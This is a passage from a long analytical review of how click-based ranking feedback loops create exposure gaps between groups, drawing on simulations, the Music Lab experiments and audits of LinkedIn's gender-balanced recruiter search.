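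Another experiment gave one side a head start. The first visitors were all right-leaning, followed by an equal number of left-leaning visitors and then a balanced audience, so the two sides were equally represented overall. After 3,000 visitors, the researchers measured how far each side's clicks were out of proportion to its relevance. Click counting was the method most sensitive to the head start. The early visitors had lifted right-leaning articles to the top, and the left-leaning visitors who came next had to look further down for theirs.

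With the corrected estimates, the imbalance was the same whatever the size of the first block, although sorting by relevance still kept it high. The researchers made the arrival pattern adversarial, so we can't infer from the result how often a real audience gives one side such a lead. The visitors also followed the same position curve that the correction used, whereas a real site has to estimate its curve. The Music Lab experiment, in which real listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, is a better guide to how people respond to early popularity.

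### How a loop between items becomes a loop between groups

If two groups are equally relevant and every search starts from a random order, group A gets the first click in some searches and group B in others. Each search may lock in an arbitrary order, but the two groups' average exposure will be about the same across thousands of searches. A lasting gap between groups requires something that consistently favours one of them.

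A model that scores people by shared features can widen an exposure gap between groups. If three men and three women are equally relevant applicants, ranked in alternating order with a man first, the women get 25% less exposure and so 25% fewer clicks. With everyone's relevance at 0.5, their click rate is 0.24, against 0.31 for the men. If the system kept a separate click counter for each person, the order would tend to stay the same. But suppose it scores people by their features, and the profiles differ only in ways that go with gender, such as a women's college or a career break. Profiles with those features get 25% fewer clicks, so the model scores all three women below all three men. The women's exposure shortfall then rises from 25% to 45%, the largest that any order of these six people can produce.

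The same model also scores people whom no employer has seen yet. A woman who joins the site tomorrow starts with a lower score than a man who joins the same day, because earlier women got low scores from their positions, so the gap continues even after the people in the original list have left.

Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, found this kind of inheritance among products and short videos. Many recommenders learn from the history of who chose what, but a new item has no history. One solution is to train a second model to predict the first model's scores from an item's text or pictures. Meehan and Pauwels tested three such models. On data from Amazon's electronics store, they held back 12,601 items to serve as new ones.

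The GoRec model gave 50 items 27.6% of all places in users' top-20 lists, about 70 times what they would have received if places were shared evenly. Another 1,326 items appeared in nobody's list. The overexposed items often resembled very popular older ones, typically from the top 1%. This resemblance predicted demand poorly, and some items that only a handful of users wanted received tens of thousands of places.

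A simpler method, which compared each new item with what the user had already chosen instead of imitating the first model, spread exposure more evenly. On the main measure of ranking quality, its top-20 lists were slightly better than GoRec's, but its top-50 lists were worse. This suggests that the inherited bias came more from imitating the first model's scores than from using text and pictures. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but the items don't belong to demographic groups, so it can't show how much of a handicap a new job candidate would inherit.

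### When the users are prejudiced

Employers' own preferences can also push every search in the same direction. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, study clicks from users who mark down one group. They call this group membership bias and model it with a multiplier, β:

probability of a click = v(j) × β × relevance

β is 1 for the favoured group and lower for the other group. A β of 0.8, for example, means that users who look at members of the other group click on them 20% less often than their relevance warrants. Relevance here means a person's suitability, judged without regard to group, rather than the share of employers who would want her.

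Suppose two accountants each have a suitability of 0.5, and the one in position 2 belongs to a group with β = 0.8. Her click rate is 0.63 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.25, half that of the accountant above her. If the site corrects for position, its estimate of her relevance rises to 0.40. This is still 20% below her true suitability, and the gap looks like a real difference in relevance. Users' prejudices can therefore distort relevance estimates even when a site corrects perfectly for position bias.

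A cut-off can harm the affected group much more than the multiplier β would alone. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the site treats everyone above 0.5 as suitable. Vardasbi and colleagues derive the share of suitable people in the affected group who still pass as 2 − 1/β. This share is 75% when β = 0.8, 33% when β = 0.6, and zero when β = 0.5.

The researchers then applied multipliers of 0.8 and 0.6, with some random variation, to real datasets. One contained scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, grouped by gender. The researchers measured the quality of each ranking on a scale where a perfect order scores 1. They also calculated how much exposure each group would deserve under the proportional standard if the site treated the biased scores as accurate.

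| Dataset | β | Ranking quality | Affected group's target exposure, relative to the other group's, as a share of the correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam | 0.8 | 0.989 | 0.80 |
| Entrance exam | 0.6 | 0.970 | 0.60 |
| Web search (MSLR) | 0.8 | 0.975 | 0.81 |
| Web search (MSLR) | 0.6 | 0.780 | 0.63 |

In the exam data, the stronger bias lowered ranking quality by only 3% but cut the affected group's relative share of exposure by 40%. A site that monitored only how useful its lists were to searchers could easily miss the problem, and one that tried to divide exposure in proportion to relevance would set the wrong shares.

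A site can measure position bias by swapping profiles between positions, but it can't change a candidate's group while keeping everything else the same. Vardasbi and colleagues instead assume that the two groups' true scores have the same distribution over many searches, and look for the multiplier that makes the observed distributions match. Their estimates were between 0.73 and 0.84 when the true value was 0.8, and between 0.55 and 0.65 when it was 0.6. The assumption is hard to check from clicks alone. If the groups differ in suitability, the method will count that difference as prejudice.

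The researchers chose the multipliers themselves, so these numbers show what a prejudice of a given size would do. They cite user studies as evidence that such bias exists, including one in which people rated career search results higher when they matched stereotypes. Bias doesn't always favor the expected group. In *Race, Gender and Beauty* (2020), a hiring experiment, participants chose female candidates more often than male ones and Asian candidates more often than white ones, but Black candidates less often. A site that learned from those choices would rank women higher.

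### Dwell time

A click shows only that something in the list looked promising. Dwell time gives more information about what happened after the click, and can help distinguish a profile that held an employer's attention from one she closed at once. Morik and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't have to be yes or no. A video service, for example, could use the percentage of each video that a user watched.

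But dwell time exists only for items that people open. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines 27 months of data from recruiters at the job site Jobindex. On average, they viewed 105.7 CVs per job, clicked 23.7 and contacted 22.95 candidates. If recruiters have to click to open the full CV, more than three-quarters of the CVs they viewed would have no dwell time. The median job had 16 clicks and 21 contacts, so for at least some jobs recruiters contacted people whose CVs they had never clicked. A system that treated missing dwell time as a lack of interest would misjudge those candidates.

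The effect of position also depends on whether a site totals dwell time or averages it. Suppose employers spend 60 seconds on each profile they open for our two equally relevant accountants, in positions 1 and 2. Over 100 searches, the first accountant collects 3,000 seconds and the second about 1,890, the same 37% shortfall as with clicks. If the site instead averages the time per opening, both get 60 seconds and the effect of position disappears. The Expedia data give some reason to think that rank distorts behaviour after a click less than it distorts clicks themselves, since a hotel's position in the random lists made no difference to bookings once a traveller had clicked. The average could still mislead if the few employers who open a low-ranked profile are unusually patient or keen.

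Average dwell time also depends on an item's length and format. A three-page CV takes longer to read than a one-page CV of the same quality. Someone who finishes a 30-second clip has watched 100% of it, while someone who stops halfway through a ten-minute video has watched 50% but stayed for 300 seconds. Ranking by seconds favours the long video, and ranking by percentage favours the clip. If one group of creators makes mostly short clips, the choice of measure alone can move the whole group up or down in the rankings.

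An employer may spend a long time on a profile because she likes it or because she can't work out what the candidate did during a gap in employment. In *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023), which reports interviews with recruiters and job seekers, recruiters said that gaps in a CV, too little detail and too much detail all made candidates harder to assess. All the recruiters also described lack of time as a problem. When someone is working quickly, a short visit may mean that she easily decided in the candidate's favour.

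There is better evidence that companies use clicks than that they use dwell time. Travel sites fit their rankings to past clicks and bookings, and the Jobindex data include clicks and contacts. De Pasquale and colleagues list purchase history, dwell time and search patterns among the signals most platforms collect, but they are describing the industry in general. A platform may also record a signal without training on it, or give it very little weight.

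### When do loops amplify, persist or fade?

Clicks and dwell time affect the next ranking in different ways. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five kinds by which part of the system a decision changes. They illustrated each kind by simulating a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommended an item to a user if it predicted a more than 50% chance that the user would be interested.

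| Loop | What the recommendation changes | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays on the platform | One group fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | What people want | Interests moved to the extremes |
| Feature | The recorded behaviour used to score people | An initial underestimate of one group disappeared |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The error vanished quickly for one group and much later for the other |
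| Outcome | The response itself | Predictions settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other |

Training a ranking on the clicks it produces creates a model loop, because a candidate's position determines how much data the site collects about her. Viewing time can create a feature loop, because how long someone spends on an item depends on whether the platform suggested it. Several loops can run at once. For example, a low-ranked candidate may get fewer clicks, rewrite her profile to suit the algorithm and eventually leave the site. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour strategically to get a better decision.

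In the feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, but the loop faded because each recommendation gave the platform accurate new information about what a user wanted. Click counts don't reliably correct errors this way, because they record the same zero for an unseen item as for a rejected one. In the model loop, the platform learned about a user only if it showed her the item. In one group, only a few users with unusually high scores saw it, and data from them eventually allowed the platform to correct its error. If it had shown the item to nobody in that group, it would have had no data to learn from.

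In most of the simulated examples, the groups differed widely from the start, with average interest in the item at 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The fall from 504 users to 89 also depended on assuming that each new user was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The simulations show how each loop can work, but the numbers aren't forecasts for real platforms.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening and found that choices became more concentrated on popular items, quickly at first and then more slowly, as if approaching a ceiling. The simulations started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, and both datasets showed this pattern. The researchers tried eight recommendation algorithms, retrained each one every month, and varied how often users followed recommendations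 instead of choosing for themselves.

That ceiling varied with the algorithm and the type of product. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all the sales. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Amazon figure after two years was 0.71 if users ignored recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. The effect was much milder on Last.fm, where the top tracks gained almost no new listeners and their extra plays came mostly from people who already listened to them. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to a user's past choices, brought new listeners to niche music.

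Each person's own choices became less varied over time at every level of recommendation use, even when nobody followed a recommendation, so recommendations don't explain all of the change. Part of the reason may be the rule for independent choices, which favours repetition by drawing 40% of the options from generally popular items and another 40% from the user's own favourites.

Exposure losses can grow further when people can leave a site, because a fixed set of positions no longer limits them. In a tutorial, De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators and 210 users. Two groups of 100 users prefer the first creator, and the remaining ten users prefer the second. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second creator gets 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8% of the exposure. Creators in the example tend to leave if they get less than 10%, so she has about a 0.5% chance of staying.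 Once she has gone, the best remaining option for her ten users has a relevance of 0.2 instead of 0.9. Accurate recommendations can therefore drive out a creator whom some users value highly. De Pasquale and colleagues chose the 10% threshold themselves, and a creator with other reasons to stay might accept less exposure.

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, ask when a loop of this kind drives out users. In their model, a platform tries to tell from a user's data whether she has popular or niche tastes. People come back more often when it guesses right and less often when it guesses wrong, and the platform keeps retraining on whoever comes. Niche users start to drift away if the popular group's share of users exceeds

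N ÷ (N + S)

N measures the strength of the signal in the niche group's data, and S measures how much the two groups' data overlap. Both also depend on how often the groups visit. If S equals N, the threshold is 50%. If S is twice N, it drops to 33%. If S is negative, the groups' data run in opposite directions, so the platform can tell the groups apart and both stay, whatever their sizes.

The group that wins doesn't have to be a majority. In one simulation, the threshold was 35%, so the niche users left when the two groups were the same size, and both groups stayed when the popular group made up only 25% of users. Early progress also doesn't guarantee a good result. In another simulation with equal groups, the threshold started at 53% and both groups at first came back more often, so the platform would have seemed to be serving both well. But the popular group's visits grew faster, which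 lowered the threshold to 49%, and the niche users then began to leave.

Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service, including clicks and the positions in which songs appeared. Close to half of the users who listened mainly to niche music went 30 days in a row without using the service, compared with about a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular music. The researchers fitted their model to the data, and it predicted that the niche users would leave. This match gives the model some support, but it doesn't establish that poor recommendations drove people away. Niche listeners may also leave because the catalogue lacks the music they want, and the researchers did not test the effect of recommendations by changing them.

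## Do experiments with real people show a winner-take-all effect?

In most of the simulations described so far, researchers decided in advance how users would respond to a ranking. Experiments with real people show that displaying popularity makes the leading items more successful and their identity harder to predict. The effect is strongest when the list is also sorted by popularity, but it is far from winner-take-all.

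### Eight versions of the same music chart

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could choose from a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors listened to each song they chose, rated it and could then download it. The two experiments involved 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for American teenagers.

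A hit song might owe its success to its quality or to a lucky start, and no one can tell which from a single chart. The researchers therefore ran several charts at once. They randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. These counts started at zero in every world. The researchers measured each song's appeal by its share of downloads in the independent condition. If appeal alone determined success, all eight worlds would have produced much the same chart.

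In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column sorted by downloads, while those in the independent condition saw a column in random order. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that with the unsorted grid, visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the sorted column, they had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle of the chart.

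The table gives average results as listed by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares. Unpredictability is the average difference, in percentage points, between a song's download shares in two different worlds.

| Experiment | Download counts | Inequality | Unpredictability |
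|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random grid | Hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, random grid | Shown | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 2, single column | Hidden, random order | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 2, single column | Shown, sorted by downloads | 0.51 | 1.3 |

The 48 songs had an average share of 2.1%. In the sorted worlds, a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points from one world to the next, more than half the average share. Every sorted world was also more unequal than every unsorted one. Salganik and Watts estimated that sorting increased unpredictability by about 50%, but the evidence for this is weaker, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

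Quality still limited the effect of luck. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The shares of the most appealing songs varied most between worlds, so a good song could be a modest success in one and a huge hit in another.

### How much of the effect comes from position?

Sorting the songs made the download counts easier to compare, but it also put the popular songs at the top, where position bias would help them even if nobody looked at the counts. No condition sorted the songs by popularity but hid the counts, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The visitors also changed between the experiments, from 36% female to 74%, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

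Krumme and colleagues found that even in the independent condition, where visitors saw no counts and the order was random, visitors were more likely to try songs near the top of the column. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the data and also concluded that people may respond to popularity itself much less than the sorted worlds suggest. A recruiting site that ranks candidates by past clicks usually has no reason to show employers the click totals, so the part of the effect due to position is most relevant to it.

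Krumme and colleagues also argue that popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This resembles the Expedia result, in which a hotel's position affected clicks but not bookings after a click. Their model, in which the counts influence only which songs people try, reproduces the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments fairly closely. But some of their evidence comes from visitors who never saw any counts, so it can't be used to tell how counts affect downloads. In the second experiment, people who saw the counts downloaded 40% of the songs they heard, while people who didn't see them downloaded 38%. The counts may have slightly swayed people's decisions to download, or led them to better songs.

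In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues ran randomised experiments with science stories, varying the ranking and whether readers saw other people's ratings. They concluded that social influence doesn't inevitably make success unpredictable, and that the outcome depends on how a site presents its items.

### Does a false lead last?

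In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let a chart of song downloads form and then inverted it, so new visitors saw the least popular song listed with the most downloads and the most popular with the fewest. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

The original worlds also corrected themselves to some extent. Hashemi and colleagues applied a test from *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a 2022 chapter by Arnout van de Rijt. They split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' appeal in the independent condition. The later downloads followed appeal more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. On average, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the unsorted worlds and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the sorted ones.

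However, early visitors had a lasting influence when the songs were sorted. The first 30 people in a sorted world made about 42 downloads, less than one per song. Those downloads correlated at 0.72 with the choices of the nearly 700 people who came afterwards, while the songs' appeal correlated at 0.56 with their shares in these worlds. In the unsorted worlds, the correlations were 0.32 for the first 30 visitors' downloads and 0.74 for appeal. Sorting therefore made an early lead matter much more, even though later visitors partly corrected it.

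It isn't clear what would happen over a longer time. Salganik and Watts saw inequality level off within each world and didn't expect more visitors to change the results much. Krumme and colleagues extended their model of the sorted worlds from 2,500 listens to 100,000, and inequality rose to 0.69. Unpredictability fell by about a third, but it nearly disappeared in simulated worlds without download counts. Simulated listeners also downloaded 51 songs per 100 listens instead of about 39, because better songs got more of the plays. In this model, download counts gain weight relative to a song's own appeal as they grow. That assumption matters far more after 100,000 listens than after the few thousand in the experiment.

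Salganik and Watts also repeated the sorted experiment with 2,930 people, who were older, more often male and more international than the first group. Their tastes also differed. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half of the chart in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Inequality was about the same as before, but success was more predictable. The researchers suspect this was because the new participants listened to twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unheard. However, the new estimate of unpredictability rests on a single comparison because there were only two worlds. If their explanation is right, early luck should matter less when an employer reads thirty profiles than when an employer reads three.

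### Other evidence on visible popularity

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a field experiment on a website similar to Reddit. Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some of more than 100,000 new comments a fake positive vote and others a fake negative one. Comments with the fake positive vote were more likely to get further positive votes. The fake negative vote also attracted more negative votes, but other users more than offset these with positive ones, and the net result did not differ significantly from that of untreated comments.

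Popularity counts can also change what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues asked 1,008 people to choose a small black-and-white image, alter it and add the new version to a shared collection. They ran 128 separate collections and, in half of them, showed how often earlier participants had chosen each image. The counts raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69. They also made the images less varied, partly because people made smaller changes to the ones they chose.

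The increase in inequality was modest, perhaps because each participant saw only the 12 latest images, so no image could stay visible indefinitely. Participants were also trying to make images that others would choose, which gave them a reason to copy images that had already succeeded. For most of the experiment, separate raters found the images made with counts less creative and less attractive. That difference shrank or reversed towards the end, although the reversal could be due to chance.

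Hashemi and colleagues reran the Music Lab design with AI agents based on 13 language models, which read song lyrics instead of listening to music. Most of these populations followed the crowd more than the human visitors had, and they corrected themselves less reliably. Most of the models showed little position bias when the songs were in random order, which suggests they responded mainly to the counts. The songs and the task were different from the originals, so the comparison with people is rough.

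### When a smaller class gains

A small class of items can benefit from a popularity ranking. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) identified this effect in a model and then tested it with pictures of cats and dogs.

Suppose a site lists three left-leaning news sources and 17 right-leaning ones. Of 100 readers, 40 want a left-leaning source, 40 want a right-leaning one and 20 click whatever is near the top. The three left-leaning sources get about 13 clicks each from the readers who want them, while the 17 right-leaning sources get only about 2.4 each. Sorting by clicks moves the left-leaning sources to the top, where they also get most of the other 20 clicks, for a total of nearly 60. If there were 17 left-leaning sources and three right-leaning ones, the left-leaning sources would together get only a little over 40.

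Germano and colleagues recruited 786 people online and asked each to choose one of 20 pictures from a vertical list of labelled buttons. The cat pictures started at the top and the dog pictures at the bottom. For some participants the order never changed, and for others the site re-sorted the list by clicks after each choice. About 100 people took part in each version.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Dogs' share of clicks, fixed order | Dogs' share of clicks, sorted by popularity |
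|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

Under the popularity ranking, three dog pictures together attracted more clicks than 17 did. Each of the three got about 24% of all clicks, compared with 3% for each of the 17. The dog pictures' combined share was highest when there were eight of them. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance, since 65% of the people who saw that version called themselves dog people, compared with 55% in the versions with three and 17.

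The experiment ran each version only once. Because every click changed the list for the next person, 100 participants in one version produced a single history, and Music Lab showed how much such histories can differ. Dog people also outnumbered cat people by 55% to 30%, so most participants preferred the class with fewer items. In the researchers' simulations, having fewer items still brought a class more clicks even when seven times as many users preferred the other class.

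Their formal model also assumes that readers with no preference would choose from the class of three as often as from the class of 17 if the list were unranked. Each item in the smaller class therefore gets nearly six times as many of these readers' clicks as each item in the larger class, before the ranking has any effect. If these readers picked items at random instead, only 15% of their clicks would go to the smaller class, and its rise would depend on readers who deliberately looked for it. By the same reasoning, three data analysts in a list of financial analysts could rise quickly if enough employers wanted a data analyst. Being few wouldn't help the women in a list of accountants if no employers were looking for women in particular.

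### From unequal items to unequal groups

Music Lab measured inequality between songs, not between groups of musicians. As with the feedback loops in the previous section, lucky early leads average out between equally appealing groups unless something, such as the order in which items first appear, consistently favours one of them.

More than half of all participants called themselves dog people, but when a fixed list kept the cat pictures on top, the dogs never got more than 44% of the clicks. Re-sorting by popularity reversed this because many people were willing to scroll down to find a dog. A group that starts at the bottom without such determined supporters would not rise this way.

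Even a slight bias in which songs take the lead could create an exposure gap between groups. Suppose a song by a woman and a song by a man are equally appealing, and in every sorted world one of them comes first and the other ends up in the middle of the chart. About 50% of visitors listen to the first-place song and 5% to the one in the middle. If each song comes first in half of the worlds, both reach an average of 27.5% of visitors. If the man's song comes first in 60% of them, it reaches an average of 32% and the woman's reaches 23%, which is 28% fewer listeners.

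## Which candidates do recruiters' search tools put first?

Recruiters' search tools rank people, so an exposure gap affects who hears about a job. LinkedIn has published how it tries to balance men and women in its results, and outside researchers have since checked those results. Other studies cover résumé sites, freelance marketplaces and a Danish job portal. Women usually ranked lower or appeared less often than men, but no study could establish that recruiters' clicks had widened the gap.

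### How LinkedIn balances a list

In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi describe a change they and their colleagues made to LinkedIn Recruiter, a paid tool for finding and messaging candidates. A model scores each matching candidate by how likely the search is to end in a successful hire. Before the list appears, another program re-ranks it so that each gender's share of the top places stays close to its share of all matching candidates. If 30% of the matching accountants are women, women should fill about 30% of the top 10, the top 25 and the top 100.

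The re-ranking algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top down. If p is a group's share of the matching candidates, the first k places should include at least k × p people from that group, rounded down, and at most k × p, rounded up. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

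Suppose 30% of the matching accountants are women and every man scores higher than every woman. At place 3, the minimum number of women is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so men take the first three places. At place 4, it is 1.2, which rounds down to one, so the highest-scoring woman goes there. The next two women take places 7 and 10. Without the rule, the top ten would include women only if the search matched fewer than ten men.

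This top ten has the right number of women, but they are still low in the list. On the logarithmic curve, their average exposure is 0.35, which is 30% less than the men's 0.50. An employer who reads only the first three profiles sees no women. DetGreedy controls how many people from each group have appeared by each position in the list, and when the numbers don't divide evenly, the higher-scoring group benefits.

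Geyik and colleagues measure balance with a formula called Skew:

Skew of a group at k = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ group's share of all matching candidates)

A Skew of zero means the group has exactly its share, and a negative Skew means it has less. If the top ten had two women instead of three, the women's Skew would be ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) = −0.41 and the men's would be ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7) = 0.13. MinSkew is the lowest Skew of any group, here −0.41. In DetGreedy's list, MinSkew at ten places is zero despite the 30% exposure gap, because Skew counts first place and tenth place the same.

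LinkedIn tested re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the rest saw lists sorted by score. Geyik and colleagues call a list representative if every gender meets its minimum among the top results, however many results are counted.

| Measure | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
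| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

The number of messages recruiters sent, and the number candidates answered positively, did not change significantly. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which reordering people with similar scores made the results only slightly worse for the employer.

With natural logarithms, a MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77% of its proportionate share of the top 100, and −0.011 means that it had about 99%. The first figure is somewhat uncertain because a worked example in the paper gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, the base-10 value, although the paper's formula calls for the natural logarithm, −0.69. If the trial results also used base 10, the worse-off gender had 55% of its share before the change and 97% after it.

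MinSkew also doesn't show which gender is worse off, which could be women in one search and men in the next. So the trial showed that the lists were unbalanced, but not that they disadvantaged women overall. Even a random order would produce some imbalance. If half of a large pool are women and the top 100 are chosen at random, the average MinSkew is about −0.09, so chance could explain roughly a third of the original −0.259.

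The trial did not test for a feedback loop. Geyik and colleagues report averages for the whole period, not whether the gap grew or shrank during it. Because DetGreedy works on finished scores, it could also hide a loop. If biased clicks kept lowering every woman's score, the algorithm would still give women their minimum number of places, and MinSkew would stay near zero.

LinkedIn chose DetGreedy over three other algorithms partly because it was simpler and, in simulations, kept the highest-scoring candidates nearest the top. But Geyik and colleagues' proof that it always meets the minimums covers at most three groups, so it doesn't apply to balancing two genders and two age bands at once, which makes four groups.

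### An outside audit of LinkedIn

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, checked LinkedIn's results without access to its internal data. They ran 78 searches from New York State and recorded about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used plain job titles, such as "civil engineer", and the team collected the first 200 results for each. The other 38 were narrow searches based on job adverts, most of them designed to return fewer than 1,000 people. For these, they could collect the whole list and calculate what share of the matching candidates were women.

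The researchers used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the tool at $170 a month. It hides the details of anyone more than three steps away from the account holder in LinkedIn's network, so they focused on searches with few hidden candidates. LinkedIn doesn't show recruiters a candidate's gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. Two of them checked 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with the inferred gender 95% of the time.

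Thirty of the narrow searches had lists complete enough for the main comparison. In nearly all of them, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, and the gap looked close to zero after about place 75. Behzad and colleagues took this as a sign that LinkedIn probably still balances its lists, but less effectively at the top.

The shrinking gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. As the count covers more of a list, a group's share of the counted places has to approach its share of the whole list, whatever the order. Six of the eight most complete lists contained between 111 and 166 people, so the first 75 places covered about half or more of each of those six.

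The gap may not have shrunk much either. The researchers judged it from charts whose colour scale ran from −80 to +80 percentage points, which makes differences of a few points hard to see. In their averages for the narrow searches, women were 4.6 points below their share in the top 25 and 5.3 points below it in the top 100, while men were 1.1 and 2.2 points below theirs. The difference between women and men hardly changed, at 3.5 points in the top 25 and 3.1 in the top 100. Both genders can fall short at once, probably because people with hidden or unlabelled profiles also take up places.

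### Does LinkedIn's published figure still hold?

The team also calculated MinSkew for 72 searches to compare it with LinkedIn's figure of −0.011. The last column of the table gives the average that chance alone would produce if half of a large pool were women.

| Places counted | MinSkew in the audit | Worse-off gender's share, relative to its share of the pool | MinSkew from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
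| 25 | −0.360 | 70% | −0.19 |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% | −0.12 |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% | −0.09 |

All four audit figures are significantly below −0.011, but so are the chance figures, which means a list in random order would fail the same test. The comparison shows whether the lists were as balanced as LinkedIn's published method should make them, but not whether LinkedIn's scores disadvantage women.

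A random order is the better standard for that question. When the researchers shuffled the candidates, women's average Skew in the top 25 was −0.105. In the real lists, it was −0.144 for the narrow searches and −0.253 for the job titles. In the narrow searches, where the researchers had the best information about the pool, women were therefore only slightly worse off than in a random order. The difference was larger for the job titles, but the researchers had seen only the first 200 results for those searches.

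The audit is stronger evidence that DetGreedy wasn't working as LinkedIn described it in 2019. If 30% of the pool are women, DetGreedy puts at least seven women in the first 25 places and 30 in the first 100, so the women's Skew can't fall below −0.07 in the top 25 or below zero in the top 100. If 5% of the gender labels were wrong at random, the count of women in the top 100 would typically be off by about two, and an undercount of two would lower the Skew by about 0.04 in an evenly split pool. Rounding and labelling errors are both far too small to explain −0.213, which is much nearer to LinkedIn's figure before the change than after it.

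This may be because LinkedIn has changed its method since 2019 or doesn't apply it in Recruiter Lite. LinkedIn may also balance each list using its own gender labels, or over a larger pool that includes people Recruiter Lite hides. At least 34 of the 72 searches used job titles, for which the researchers didn't know the full pool. But women's Skew was also often sharply negative near the top in the 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates. Most of those 12 searches were for software, data or AI jobs, so they provide little evidence about accountants or nurses.

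The team also compared the results for each job title with women's share of that occupation nationally. By that measure, women had too few of the early places for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men had too few for human resources managers and interior designers. These national shares may differ from those in New York.

The researchers found no consistent pattern by race. They could only separate white candidates from everyone else, and their race labels matched human judgements 72% of the time, so the audit could easily have missed a real difference.

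### Who stays near the top?

To measure how long candidates stay visible, Behzad and colleagues collected the results of many of the searches on five consecutive days. They calculated a churn rate, the share of people in the top 25 who had dropped out by a later day. In the searches for job titles, 81% of the women and 73% of the men had dropped out after four days.

For the narrow searches, the researchers report that women's churn rate was about 0.07 higher than men's in the top 25 and top 50. In their fitted model, which covers 48 searches, the difference is 0.071 for the top 25 and 0.037 for the top 50, both statistically significant. There is no clear difference for the top 75 or top 100.

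A higher churn rate means that an individual woman has less time near the top, but it doesn't necessarily reduce women's total exposure, because other women may replace those who leave. One possible explanation for the higher rate is that women start lower. Someone in place 24 needs to slip only two places to leave the top 25, while someone in place 5 needs to slip 21. The researchers' model didn't account for starting position. They also couldn't tell whether people disappeared because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reshuffled the list.

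These repeated searches can detect change, but not a feedback loop driven by the recruiter's own clicks. LinkedIn adjusts its results to the profiles that a recruiter opens, saves or contacts. The auditors did none of these things, so that their own behaviour would not alter the lists, but this also prevented the loop from forming. They did expand the summaries on the results page, but thought this was unlikely to affect the ranking. Other recruiters' past clicks may already have influenced the scores, and the audit cannot separate that influence from differences in the candidates' profiles.

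A direct test could use two matching accounts that run the same searches every day, with one opening the top profiles and the other opening none. If the exposure gap grew only for the first account, clicks would be the likely cause. Behzad and colleagues wanted to run controlled tests with fictitious candidates, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult, and the tests also raised ethical concerns. They want LinkedIn to provide test profiles that real recruiters can't see.

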